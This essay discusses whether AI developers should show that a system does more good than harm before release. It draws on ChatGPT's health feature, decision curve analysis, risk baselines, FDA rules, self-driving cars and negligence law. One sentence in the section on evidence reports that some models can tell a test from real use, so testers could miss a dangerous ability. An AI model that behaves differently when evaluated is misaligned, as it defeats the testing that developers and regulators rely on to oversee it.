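# Should AI developers check that a system will do more good than harm before they release it?

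## The question and the terms it needs

Under one proposed standard for releasing artificial intelligence, a company should not open a system to the general public until it has good reason to believe the system will solve more problems than it creates. Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers, states a similar aim for itself, that benefits should outweigh downsides. Developers already test their systems for dangers before release. Under the proposed standard, they would also have to estimate how much good and how much harm a system will do, and have evidence for both estimates.

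OpenAI made a decision of this kind on July 23, 2026, when it released a feature that lets adults in the United States connect their medical records and Apple Health data to its chatbot, ChatGPT, and ask questions about them. OpenAI reported in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) that more than 300 million people a week were already bringing health questions to ChatGPT. Some of them get wrong answers. Nobody has published a rate of harmful error for all these users, but if one person in ten thousand received an answer that put them in danger, that would be 30,000 people every week. If good answers sent the same share of users to hospital in time, they would help just as many people.

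Before launch, hundreds of physicians had helped OpenAI write realistic health scenarios and the rubrics for scoring a model's answers, and physicians had also tested the feature itself. A limited group of users had tried an earlier version, which OpenAI announced in January in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026). In the July announcement, OpenAI also conceded that ChatGPT can still make mistakes.

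But researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai had found in February that the earlier version failed to recommend emergency care in a "significant number" of serious cases, according to Fox News' *Parents sue OpenAI after son's suicide, alleging ChatGPT encouraged him*. The day before the launch, Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued the company. He alleges that an older model, GPT-4o, played down his dizziness and blood pressure swings, that he put off treatment for about six weeks, and that he then nearly died of a blood clot in the lungs, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit* (2026). Among other things, he asked the court to halt the new feature until independent auditors verified its safety. OpenAI answered that nobody should use ChatGPT as a substitute for a doctor. OpenAI went ahead with the launch and by November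 had extended the feature to Mac and Android, according to Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms* (2026).

### From training to release

A chatbot starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers train the model. They first collect and clean huge amounts of text and other data. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, they run the model through that data and adjust the weights until it has learned general patterns. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but has not yet been refined. In post-training, developers refine it, for example by rewarding answers that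 people prefer, and alternate between refining and testing until the results meet their specification.

Developers turn the refined model into a product by combining it with a chat interface, web access, filters that block harmful requests or answers, and other software. People in the field call this combination a system. ChatGPT is a system, and GPT-5 is one of the models that have run inside it. The distinction matters for testing because a dangerous answer can result from the model itself, a filter that failed to block it, or outdated medical records that the model used.

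Release means making an AI system available to people outside the company that built it, and wide release means making it available to the general public. A company may use a model internally for some time before releasing it, and a standard that requires developers to check before release that a system will do more good than harm does not cover that use. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that the most advanced systems are often used internally first and that outsiders know little about how companies decide on such use.

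In established risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, an organization decides whether to release a product by comparing the risk it has measured with criteria it set in advance. If the risk is too high, the organization adds safeguards and measures again until the risk is acceptable. The risk that remains with the safeguards in place is called the residual risk. At OpenAI, an internal group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group assesses this risk and advises on whether a model is safe enough to deploy, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

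So the people who decide work for the company that stands to gain from the release, or sit on its board. Their procedure also has a narrower purpose than the standard. OpenAI (2026) describes the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks from advanced AI, which fits harm from a weapon better than harm from a misread blood test. These arrangements can also change. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database.

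Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm too large or irreversible for ordinary compensation or correction. The usual example is a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. A wrong answer about chest pain can also kill, but it isn't catastrophic in this sense, because a developer who learns of the error can still protect the next person who asks. Concern about catastrophic risk centers on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because nobody has much experience of what they can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The developers still released the models, with whatever residual risk the safeguards left.

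How much a developer can do at that point depends on where the model runs. ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls, so the company can retrain the model, tighten a filter, narrow access or withdraw the product. In June 2026 it gave free users a new model, GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes as better at recognizing when someone may need urgent care. Futurism's *Not a Doctor* notes that OpenAI has also retired GPT-4o, the model in Winters's complaint, during a series of safety lawsuits. None of these changes helps a person whom the old model has already harmed. A replacement model is also a new release and makes its own mistakes, so the standard would apply to it too.

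A developer that publishes a model's weights loses most of these powers, because anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and alter it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call such releases one-directional, since a company can open a closed model later but cannot reverse that step. After release, the company can no longer limit who has access, watch for abuse or roll the model back. It can publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone install it. Concordia AI, a safety organization, wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models itself. Under the standard, a company that publishes the weights therefore has to find serious errors before release, while one that hosts its model can find and fix some errors afterward.

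### The argument for the standard

The case for requiring a check before wide release comes down to four premises:

1. A release that affects many people is justified only if there is reason to expect it to do more good than harm.
2. That expectation must rest on evidence.
3. Enough evidence is available before wide release.
4. The developer is the right party to gather it.

If all four premises are true, a developer who releases a system to the public without gathering such evidence does something wrong, even if the release turns out well. The argument concerns what the developer could reasonably expect at the time of release, so a release that passes the test may still go badly. People who reject the conclusion usually dispute one particular premise, and their objections differ in kind.

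Premise 1 draws opposing moral objections. Some critics find it too weak, because the total can be positive even when a small number of people die and everyone else is only saved a trip to the clinic. Others find it too strong, since nobody asks a publisher or a toolmaker to show that a product does more good than harm, and adults are free to take risks for themselves. There may also be no total to calculate. The harms from frontier models include stolen money, physical injury, the erosion of trust and violations of rights, and Ziosi and colleagues observe that these may have no common measure. They leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. Counting benefits as well adds more items that do not share a unit.

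Requiring evidence, as premise 2 does, also determines what happens while the evidence is missing, and one objection is that waiting can do harm. If a health chatbot would save lives, then during each month of further study some people die whom it would have saved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a related difficulty for governments, which it calls the evidence dilemma. Acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. A second worry is that people can accept documents in place of knowledge. Companies in several industries prepare safety cases, which are structured arguments, with supporting evidence, that a product is safe to use in a given setting. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a safety case may create a false sense of safety when a technology's risks are numerous and poorly understood.

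The objection to premise 3 is factual. Performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice, a problem that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evaluation gap. Some models can now tell a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. It is also hard to foresee how people will use a system. OpenAI built a separate space for health conversations, then learned from its early users that more than 70% of such conversations took place outside it. This example supports the objection because the discovery required real users, but it also weakens the objection because a limited group of them was enough.

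If this premise is false, and nobody can learn enough about a new kind of system until the public is using it, premises 1 and 2 would forbid every wide release of such a system, however useful it might have been. A supporter of the standard has to accept that result or say that "enough" evidence means something well short of proof.

Someone who accepts all of this may still object to premise 4 on the grounds that the wrong party is doing the checking, since a company that needs a product to succeed is a poor judge of whether it should go on sale. Ziosi and colleagues note that in American aviation the Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Winters asks for independent auditors for the same reason. But the developer has the model, the test results and the records of use, so any outside examiner would depend on it for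 access. Open weights complicate the matter further, because someone with no connection to the company that trained a published model may turn it into a medical adviser.

### AI as a whole, one release, and whether anyone has checked

People arguing about AI releases often mix up three questions: whether AI is good for the world, whether a particular release is, and whether anyone has checked that it is.

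No single company decides whether AI is good for the world, which depends on decades of effects, including scientific discoveries, lost jobs and new weapons. The developer of a health feature decides only whether to release this version to these users now. A person can be confident that AI will transform medicine for the better and still think the July version needed another six months. It is also possible to regret the whole technology but think that, given that ChatGPT exists, this version will do some good.

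Tse and colleagues make the corresponding point about openness. They list its general benefits, including outside scrutiny, cheaper research, use in places without reliable internet and less concentration of power, but say that these do not settle whether a developer should publish the weights of any specific frontier model. Likewise, the general benefits of AI, which companies often mention first when a product is criticized, do not settle whether a specific system should be released.

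A proper estimate for a single release would also focus on the differences that release could make. More than 300 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about their health before July 23, and OpenAI could not have ended that habit by holding the feature back. The release could change the quality of the answers, once the chatbot had records to draw on, and perhaps how much people trusted them. The estimate would leave out most of the good and harm that ChatGPT was already doing, including the harm that Winters alleges, which dates from 2025 and involves an older model.

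A release can do good even if nobody checked beforehand, so whether anyone checked is also a separate question. It also has to be clear what was checked. OpenAI used the scenarios and rubrics that physicians had helped it write to assess the models' answers for accuracy, safety and whether they sent people to professional care when they should have, among other things. Every GPT-5.6 model outperformed GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, a test built on challenging health tasks. These results are evidence that the answers have improved, but they don't measure whether people who use the feature end up healthier than they would have been without it, which is what the standard is about.

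## What it means to solve more problems than one creates

Taken literally, the standard requires counting problems. Suppose a health chatbot spares 1,000 people a needless trip to the clinic but wrongly reassures ten others who are having a stroke, so they reach the hospital late. It has solved a hundred times as many problems as it has created, but few people would want it released for that reason. The count also depends on where one problem ends and the next begins. A false alarm that leads to a needless visit is one problem, or four if the lost pay, the worry and the bill count separately.

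Net benefit avoids this by taking size into account. It is the good a release does minus the harm it does, each weighted by importance and measured against a stated baseline. As a sum over the groups of people whom the release affects:

net benefit = sum over all groups of (number of people × change per person × weight)

The change is the difference between what happens to people in the group with the release and what would have happened without it, positive for a gain and negative for a loss. The weight converts different kinds of change into one unit. If the unit is one needless clinic trip avoided, the 1,000 people add 1,000 to the total, and the ten stroke patients subtract ten times the weight of a late arrival. The total is zero if one late arrival is as bad as 100 needless trips. Most people would say it is far worse, which makes the total negative. Before release, the developer can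 only use expected numbers, so the ten late arrivals might represent 10,000 people who each have a one-in-a-thousand risk of arriving late.

### Where the weights come from

Medical researchers have used a version of this calculation since 2006, when Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis, a way to judge whether a diagnostic test or prediction model improves doctors' decisions. The benefit is the number of true positives (people the test correctly flags as having the disease), and the harm is the number of false positives (people it flags by mistake).

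The weight comes from asking a doctor how many biopsies they would do, at most, to find one aggressive prostate cancer. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) imagine a doctor who would do no more than ten. This doctor does a biopsy when a patient's risk is above 10%. A risk of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, so the doctor is treating a missed cancer as nine times worse than a needless biopsy.

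*Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same ratio from gains and losses. If treating a sick person brings a profit P, and treating a healthy person brings a loss L, treatment is worthwhile when the patient's risk times P exceeds the chance that the patient is healthy times L. The two sides are equal at a threshold risk, pt, for which pt/(1 − pt) = L/P. That ratio is the cost of one false alarm, measured in true alarms, which gives the formula:

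net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × pt/(1 − pt)

Here TP is the number of true alarms, FP the number of false alarms and n the number of patients.

Suppose a tool examines 1,000 patients, finds 40 real cases and falsely flags 160 people. At a threshold of 10%, each false alarm counts one-ninth as much as a real case found, so the net benefit is 0.040 − 0.160 × 1/9, or +0.022. That is as good as finding 22 cases per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. At a threshold of 25%, each false alarm counts one-third as much, so the net benefit is 0.040 − 0.160 × 1/3, or −0.013, and it would be better not to use the tool. The tool's results are the same at both thresholds, but it does more good than harm only for people whose threshold is below 20%.

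Reasonable people set different thresholds. In the prostate example, a man with school-age children may want any dangerous cancer found early, while an older man may dread the procedure more. The threshold also depends on what can be done after the alarm. Vickers and colleagues describe a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect. It is worth taking if your risk is above 10%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would fall to 5%. For diabetes screening, *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* gives a range of roughly 5% to 30%. At 5%, the harm of 19 false alarms cancels out the benefit of finding one true case, and at 30%, it takes only two to three false alarms. So a chatbot with a single rule for when to send people to the hospital will suit some users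 and not others, even if it never misjudges anyone's risk.

Some researchers doubt that anyone can supply the weights. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* describes the profit and the loss as unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. But as Vickers and colleagues point out, a doctor who is told that a patient's risk is 40% cannot act on the number without deciding whether 40% is high. Their method doesn't require agreement on one threshold, because researchers plot the net benefit across all reasonable thresholds and check whether the tool does better than the alternatives throughout. If everyone in the example put the threshold between 5% and 15%, they could disagree about the exact figure and still agree that using the tool is better than doing nothing.

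Accuracy scores can't replace this calculation. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing all of a model's predicted risks by ten. The model would still rank patients in the same order, so a common measure of accuracy would not change. But a man whose real risk of cancer was 40% would hear that it was 4%, and would probably skip the biopsy.

### Three baselines

Besides doing nothing, another simple policy is to treat everyone, and doctors routinely biopsy all men who have a high result on a common prostate blood test. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 patients are ill. Treating everyone catches all 50 but also treats 950 people who are not ill. At a threshold of 10%, this scores −0.056, far below the tool's +0.022. But if the disease were so dangerous and the treatment so mild that the threshold was 1%, treating everyone would score 0.040 and the tool 0.038, so the tool would be the wrong choice even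 though it would still beat doing nothing.

Three common baselines for an AI release are no tool, the best available alternative, and what rivals would offer anyway. For example, users of a hypothetical symptom checker get help in time in 85 of every 100 emergencies. The table gives invented figures for how many would get help in time under each baseline, and for the difference the checker makes.

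| Baseline | User with a good doctor | User with no doctor |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 80 (sometimes waits instead of calling): +5 | 50 (decides alone): +35 |
| Best available alternative | 95 (always calls the doctor): −10 | 70 (calls a nurse line): +15 |
| What rivals would offer anyway | 83 (uses a rival's checker): +2 | 83 (uses a rival's checker): +2 |

Net benefit depends on what people would have done without the checker, so different users belong in different rows. Someone who would have used a rival's checker gains 2, and someone who would have sat at home and worried gains 35. The middle row helps the developer decide what the checker should recommend. A developer who sees the −10 can have the checker tell people with a good doctor to call that doctor. European transport regulation has a principle close to this baseline, known by its French initials GAMAB ("globally at least as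 good"). *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) explains that under this principle, a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

A release's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what already exists, or to what others would release anyway. Absolute risk is the total. Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk generally easier to measure, because catastrophes are too rare to give good evidence of their absolute probability, while a comparison between two situations can still be informative. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework for assessing the marginal risk of models with open weights. For each kind of misuse, such as voice-cloning scams, an assessor first establishes how much risk there is without open models and what defenses already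 exist, then asks how much risk the models add. According to Tse and colleagues, most evaluations still don't make such comparisons systematically.

Estimating the baseline takes separate research. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical frequencies, case studies, incident reports and expert review to estimate the risk in a world where nobody uses language models. This doesn't work in the same way for loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction, because there is no historical rate to subtract.

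A baseline that includes rivals' products also moves as they release new ones. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. With the moving baseline, every new model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. If ten releases in a row each add one percentage point to some risk, each developer can truthfully report an increase of one point, even though the total increase is ten. A commenter on the forum post *marginal risk is bs* gave a more extreme example, in which each of three developers has an 80% chance of building a superintelligence, and the first one built has a 90% chance of being deadly. The chance of disaster is 89%, compared with 86% if there were only two developers, so the third adds only about three points to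 a risk that nobody should accept.

A fixed baseline prevents this drift. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, says in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that fixed baselines offer consistency and clear benchmarks but could handicap development, depending on what other developers do. No choice of baseline can settle the moral question of whether a company may excuse a harm because a rival would have caused it anyway. But even if that excuse is accepted, the comparison with rivals often understates harm. Williams and colleagues observe that harm from bad health advice is likely to grow with the number of users. If a new checker attracts people who would never have used a rival's, its errors add to the total even if the rival's product is just as bad.

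A developer has to measure benefits and harms against the same baseline, whichever one it chooses. A company that compares a system's benefits with a world without any such tool, and its harms with those of products rivals already sell, can make almost any release look good.

### How other standards differ

Net benefit can lead to different decisions than "do no harm", "better than a human", a limit on risk or the precautionary principle, though people sometimes treat it as another name for one of these. For example, suppose 100,000 people in a region without doctors use a symptom checker for a year. It saves 30 people by sending them to the hospital, but five others die because it reassures them and they stay home.

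Compared with no tool, the checker saves a net 25 lives, so its net benefit is positive if only lives matter. It fails a strict reading of "do no harm" because five people die who would have lived without it. Much of ordinary medicine also fails that standard. A prostate biopsy, for example, is painful and can cause a dangerous infection.

If a good doctor seeing the same people would have saved 40 and lost one, the checker also fails the "better than a human" standard. That comparison is of little use to people who have no doctor. A tool can also meet the standard and still do net harm, for example if it is more accurate than a doctor but prompts many healthy people to have risky tests.

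A risk ceiling is a level of risk that a developer says it will not exceed, whatever the benefits. The checker stays within a ceiling of ten deaths per 100,000 users a year. Suppose a new version saves 300 people and causes 12 deaths. The net benefit rises from 25 lives to 288, but the checker now exceeds the ceiling. Regulators in other industries set such limits. Ziosi and colleagues cite American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not occur more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

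Under a strong version of the precautionary principle, a developer should wait as long as a grave or irreversible harm remains a real possibility. For example, the region's last clinics might close because people stop visiting them, and nobody can say how likely that is. Someone calculating net benefit would estimate the probability and include it in the calculation. Under classical decision theory, even thin evidence can be enough to act on. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a person in a hurry whose records show that one bus route takes 30 minutes on average and another takes 35. That person should take the faster route even if the difference is not statistically significant. The proposed standard for AI falls between these positions, since it requires good reason to expect a benefit but does not require ruling out every grave possibility.

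The principle has a difficulty, because waiting a year also leads to 25 deaths. The philosopher Orri Stefánsson, in an abstract listed by PhilPapers, notes that there is little consensus on how to formulate the principle. He proves impossibility results for two plausible versions, which illustrate how hard it is to reconcile it with accepting any trade-off between catastrophic risks.

### Privacy, skill and trust

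The examples so far have involved only health. But a checker that reads medical records also reduces its users' privacy. It may leave doctors less practiced at diagnosis, and it may change how much people trust medical advice, for better or worse. Each effect can be measured to some extent, for example by testing how well doctors diagnose without the tool, but the results come in different units.

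The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) distinguishes incommensurability from incomparability. Two goods are incommensurable if no common scale measures them, and incomparable if neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good. People may still be able to rank incommensurable goods. For example, a person can be sure that a cure for a fatal disease is worth some loss of privacy without being able to say how many times more it is worth. The formula for net benefit requires a common scale, but developers can decide whether to release a system by judging only whether releasing it is better than not releasing it.

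Sometimes it seems impossible even to rank two options. Suppose one version of the checker catches more emergencies, another keeps no records, and neither seems better overall. If they were exactly equal, a tiny improvement to one, such as saving each user a dollar, would make it the better version. It doesn't seem to, so they cannot be equal. In *Effectiveness analysis and value incommensurability*, Herlitz (2025) applies this argument to health itself. He supposes that curing some number of headaches is neither better nor worse than saving a life, and asks whether adding a dollar would make curing the headaches better. *Ethics2vec* (2025) gives the costs of a false positive and a false negative as a well-known example of things that lack a common measure, which would undermine the worked example above.

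One response is to keep the scores separate. Health economists usually combine length and quality of life into a single number, the quality-adjusted life year, in which a year in full health counts as 1. Herlitz compares two technologies. One extends life by ten years and improves its quality by 0.2 for eight years, for a total of 11.6. The other extends life by eight years and improves its quality by 0.5 for eight years, for a total of 12. The second ranks higher on the single number. With separate scores, the first is better for length of life and the second for quality, so neither is better overall. Separate scores can still rule out some options, since a version of the second technology that added only seven years at the same cost would be worse than the original.

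But decisions without a common scale can waste resources, which Herlitz calls value leakage. Suppose one hospital chooses between treatments A and B, which nobody can rank. Another chooses between B and an identical but $10 cheaper version of A. The first hospital picks A and the second picks B, and both choices are defensible. If each had picked the other option, patients would have received the same two treatments for $10 less. Over a thousand such pairs of decisions, the loss is $10,000.

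The other argument for pricing is that people may ignore whatever has no price. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a dollar value on the deaths and illnesses that its rules on fine particles and ozone prevent, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). The agency said its past estimates were too uncertain. ABC News (2026) reported that its administrator, Lee Zeldin, said the agency would still consider lives saved when setting limits. W. Kip Viscusi, a law professor who helped develop the government's method for pricing health risks, told Newsday that the change amounted to valuing those lives at zero and would undermine the rationale for all health and safety rules. Similarly, an AI developer who leaves privacy out of an assessment because it is hard to price risks treating it as worth nothing.

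The philosopher Joseph Raz argues against pricing some goods because they depend on people's refusal to trade them. People offered money to leave their spouse for a month are usually indignant, and Raz thinks that anyone who saw companionship and money as exchangeable would not be capable of that kind of companionship. One could say the same of a doctor who would reveal a patient's secrets for the right price. The philosopher Ruth Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. She also points out, in reply to another philosopher, that people sometimes have to compare goods they would rather not compare. A company has to make such a comparison when it decides whether to release a system that reads medical records.

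Another objection is practical, because whoever prices the harms and benefits can distort the result. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) quotes a warning that producers with better information and expertise can skew cost-benefit analysis in their own favor. AI developers have that advantage over anyone who might check their figures. The book also cites the economist Alessandro Acquisti, who considers some privacy harms "immeasurable".

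*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) allows adding up benefits and harms, but only if agreed minimum standards are met, so a large gain in entertainment could not make up for the destruction of a community's basic health. For privacy, one such standard might be that nobody's medical records go to an employer, however useful the checker is.

Above the floor, people can often state a trade-off without using money. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many patients one would put through a perfect test to find one true case. One divided by that number is the harm of the test itself, which is subtracted from the net benefit. The same question can be asked about privacy. Someone who would let a company read up to 50 people's records to find one case should subtract 0.020 from the earlier tool's +0.022, which leaves it barely worthwhile. Someone who would stop at 30 people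 should subtract 0.033, which means the tool does more harm than good. A person who can neither name a number nor rank the two outcomes has no good reason to believe that the release would do more good than harm, and under the proposed standard would have to vote against it.

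## What medicine, road safety and liability law require before release

Regulators and courts in other fields have long had to decide when a company may sell a product that will help some people and hurt others. Their rules differ in who must prove what, what counts as evidence and which baseline the product must beat. In the United States, a company needs a regulator's approval before it can sell a heart drug, while a company that sells ladders doesn't need prior approval but may have to pay damages if one collapses.

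### Drugs and devices

The rule for new drugs is the closest match to the standard proposed for AI. Before a company can market a drug in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must find it safe and effective. Since any drug can harm someone, "safe" means that the benefits outweigh the risks, according to the FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023). The company submits the evidence, and the FDA judges it.

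Sponsors usually run three phases of trials. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to between 20 and 100 people, mainly to find out what dose the body tolerates. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients who have the disease, and gives a first indication of whether the drug works. In phase 3, several hundred to about 3,000 patients receive either the drug or a comparison treatment, usually at random, so that researchers can attribute a difference in outcomes to the drug. By the FDA's rough figures, 70% of drugs get through phase 1, a third of those get through phase 2, and 25% to 30% of the remainder get through phase 3, so about one in 16 gets through all three. Companies were confident enough in all of these drugs to pay for trials, so a developer's confidence in an untested product is weak evidence that it will help people.

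FDA reviewers use judgment, rather than a formula, to decide whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. They tolerate more risk when no other treatment exists, and less when safer treatments exist or when healthy people would take the drug to prevent a disease. They also consider risks to people other than the intended patients, such as those who might misuse a relative's opioids. Because the FDA judges the effect on all intended patients together, it may reject a drug that some of them would choose to take despite the risks. But if it can identify a subgroup for whom the benefits outweigh the risks, it can approve the drug for that subgroup alone.

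The FDA does not require certainty before it approves a drug, and waiting for more evidence delays treatment for patients who would benefit from the drug. A trial with 3,000 patients will usually miss a side effect that affects one person in 10,000. The FDA can respond to such gaps by requiring warnings, restrictions on use or further studies after the drug goes on sale.

Many medical devices face an easier test. The maker of a high-risk device, such as a pacemaker, must give the FDA reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective, and the agency weighs probable benefit against probable injury. For most moderate-risk devices, the maker only has to show that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and nobody has to check again whether the older device did more good than harm.

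MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that uses generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. Patients do use generative AI, but in products the FDA has not authorized.

### AI health tools outside review

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on January 29, the FDA explains the four conditions for the exemption:

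1. The software does not analyze medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information of the kind found in records, lab reports and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's judgment and does not replace or direct it.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA has also said it will not enforce the device rules against some software that gives a doctor a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble for a doctor to consider can qualify. But a program that predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours cannot, because the FDA does not think a doctor has time to check the reasoning behind an urgent recommendation.

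These exceptions depend on a professional who can catch mistakes. Software that gives recommendations to patients lacks that safeguard, and the FDA states that such software meets the definition of a device. Yet commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the agency's purview, according to MedTech Dive. Whether the FDA regulates a product depends largely on what the maker says it is for. OpenAI says its health feature is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, and KALW (2026), a San Francisco radio station, noted that the FDA might otherwise regulate the company.

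In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that this disclaimer should not be enough. The FDA can infer intended use from other evidence, including a product's design and what the maker knows about its customers. Martin and Peile argue that OpenAI knows people ask its chatbot about symptoms, and that a product without safeguards against such use is in effect designed for that use. Taken far enough, this argument would make search engines medical devices too. Martin and Peile distinguish chatbots from sites like WebMD because a chatbot tailors its answer to the user's own records, which makes the answer look like an accurate application of medical knowledge.

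Other products avoid review in different ways. The National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that the FDA revised its policy on general wellness products in January 2026 and said it would not focus its oversight on some that measure things like blood pressure. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature in 2024 that gives wellness advice, and said it did not need to submit the feature to the FDA. An FDA pilot program lets some companies collect data from real patients without prior authorization. One of these companies, Limbic, offers therapy by phone with an AI voice.

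A program that helps a cardiologist read a heart tracing needs review before release, while a chatbot that tells a frightened person whether to go to the hospital may not. These requirements don't match the risk well, because that person is less able than the cardiologist to spot a bad answer.

### Self-driving cars

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry proposed a version of the net benefit standard for automated driving. It said a government should not license an automated system unless the system promises at least to reduce harm compared with human driving, which the commission called "a positive balance of risks". If the balance is positive, some accidents that no technology could prevent do not rule out a license. The commission also gave the protection of individuals priority over utilitarian considerations, so a favorable total was not its only concern.

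Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a stricter baseline. The government must write safety principles that aim to make authorized vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads safer with these vehicles than without them. Careful and competent drivers are safer than average, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Suppose that, over the same distance, average drivers have 100 injury crashes and careful and competent ones have 60. An automated car that has 80 would meet the German test but fail the first British one.

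Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has driven enough on public roads to try out both tests. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). A company's analysis of its own product deserves some suspicion, but the error would have to be very large to hide a crash rate higher than that of human drivers. Waymo therefore passes the German test on injuries. Deaths are much rarer, so comparing them reliably takes far more miles.

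The British test is harder to apply, because nobody keeps separate crash statistics for careful and competent drivers. Waymo tried to fill this gap in 2022 by simulating real fatal crashes from Arizona, replacing one of the drivers with either its own software or a model of an alert human who never looks away from the road. The software avoided 75% of the collisions and the human model avoided 62.5%. This supports Waymo's case, although the company also built the human model.

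But a driverless car can crash less often than human drivers and still do things no competent driver would do. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no crashes or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

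These failures do not invalidate the 82% figure, but they count against Waymo under the first British test, which concerns how well the car drives. They also show why an average can mislead. A figure for all roads combined cannot establish that the cars are safer than human drivers on freeways or near police roadblocks. In response, California banned the cars from freeways but left them on city streets, where they were giving more than half a million rides a week. The FDA can similarly approve a drug for one group of patients and not another.

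American carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and states decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. Most of Waymo's evidence comes from carrying passengers on public roads, so the company could not have gathered it before release, even if a regulator had required 270 million driverless miles in advance.

### Negligence and defective design

Most products, such as ladders, need no approval before sale. If a product injures someone, its maker can be sued, and the prospect of paying damages gives makers a reason to check beforehand that their products are safe.

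American lawyers often explain negligence with a formula by Judge Learned Hand. In a 1947 case, a barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while its attendant was ashore, and Hand considered whether the owner should have kept someone on board. Under his formula, a company is negligent if it leaves out a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, times the size of the loss, L:

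B < P × L

Suppose people have ten million conversations a year with a chatbot about chest pain, and one in 100,000 leads to an injury that costs $50,000. The expected loss is 100 injuries, or $5 million, a year. If a filter that catches emergencies would prevent all 100 injuries and cost $3 million a year, leaving it out is negligent. If it would prevent only half of them, it would save $2.5 million, which is less than it costs, and the company could leave it out. The filter's burden also includes any harm it does. If it sent 10,000 healthy people to emergency rooms at $500 each, its burden would rise from $3 million to $8 million, and it would not be worth having even if it prevented every injury.

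The formula resembles a net-benefit test, but courts usually apply it to a specific precaution and not to the whole product. A chatbot that does a billion dollars' worth of good each year is still negligently designed if its maker leaves out a $3 million filter that would prevent $5 million in injuries. The two tests are the same only if the precaution is not releasing the product at all, because the burden is then all the good the release would have done and the expected loss is all the harm.

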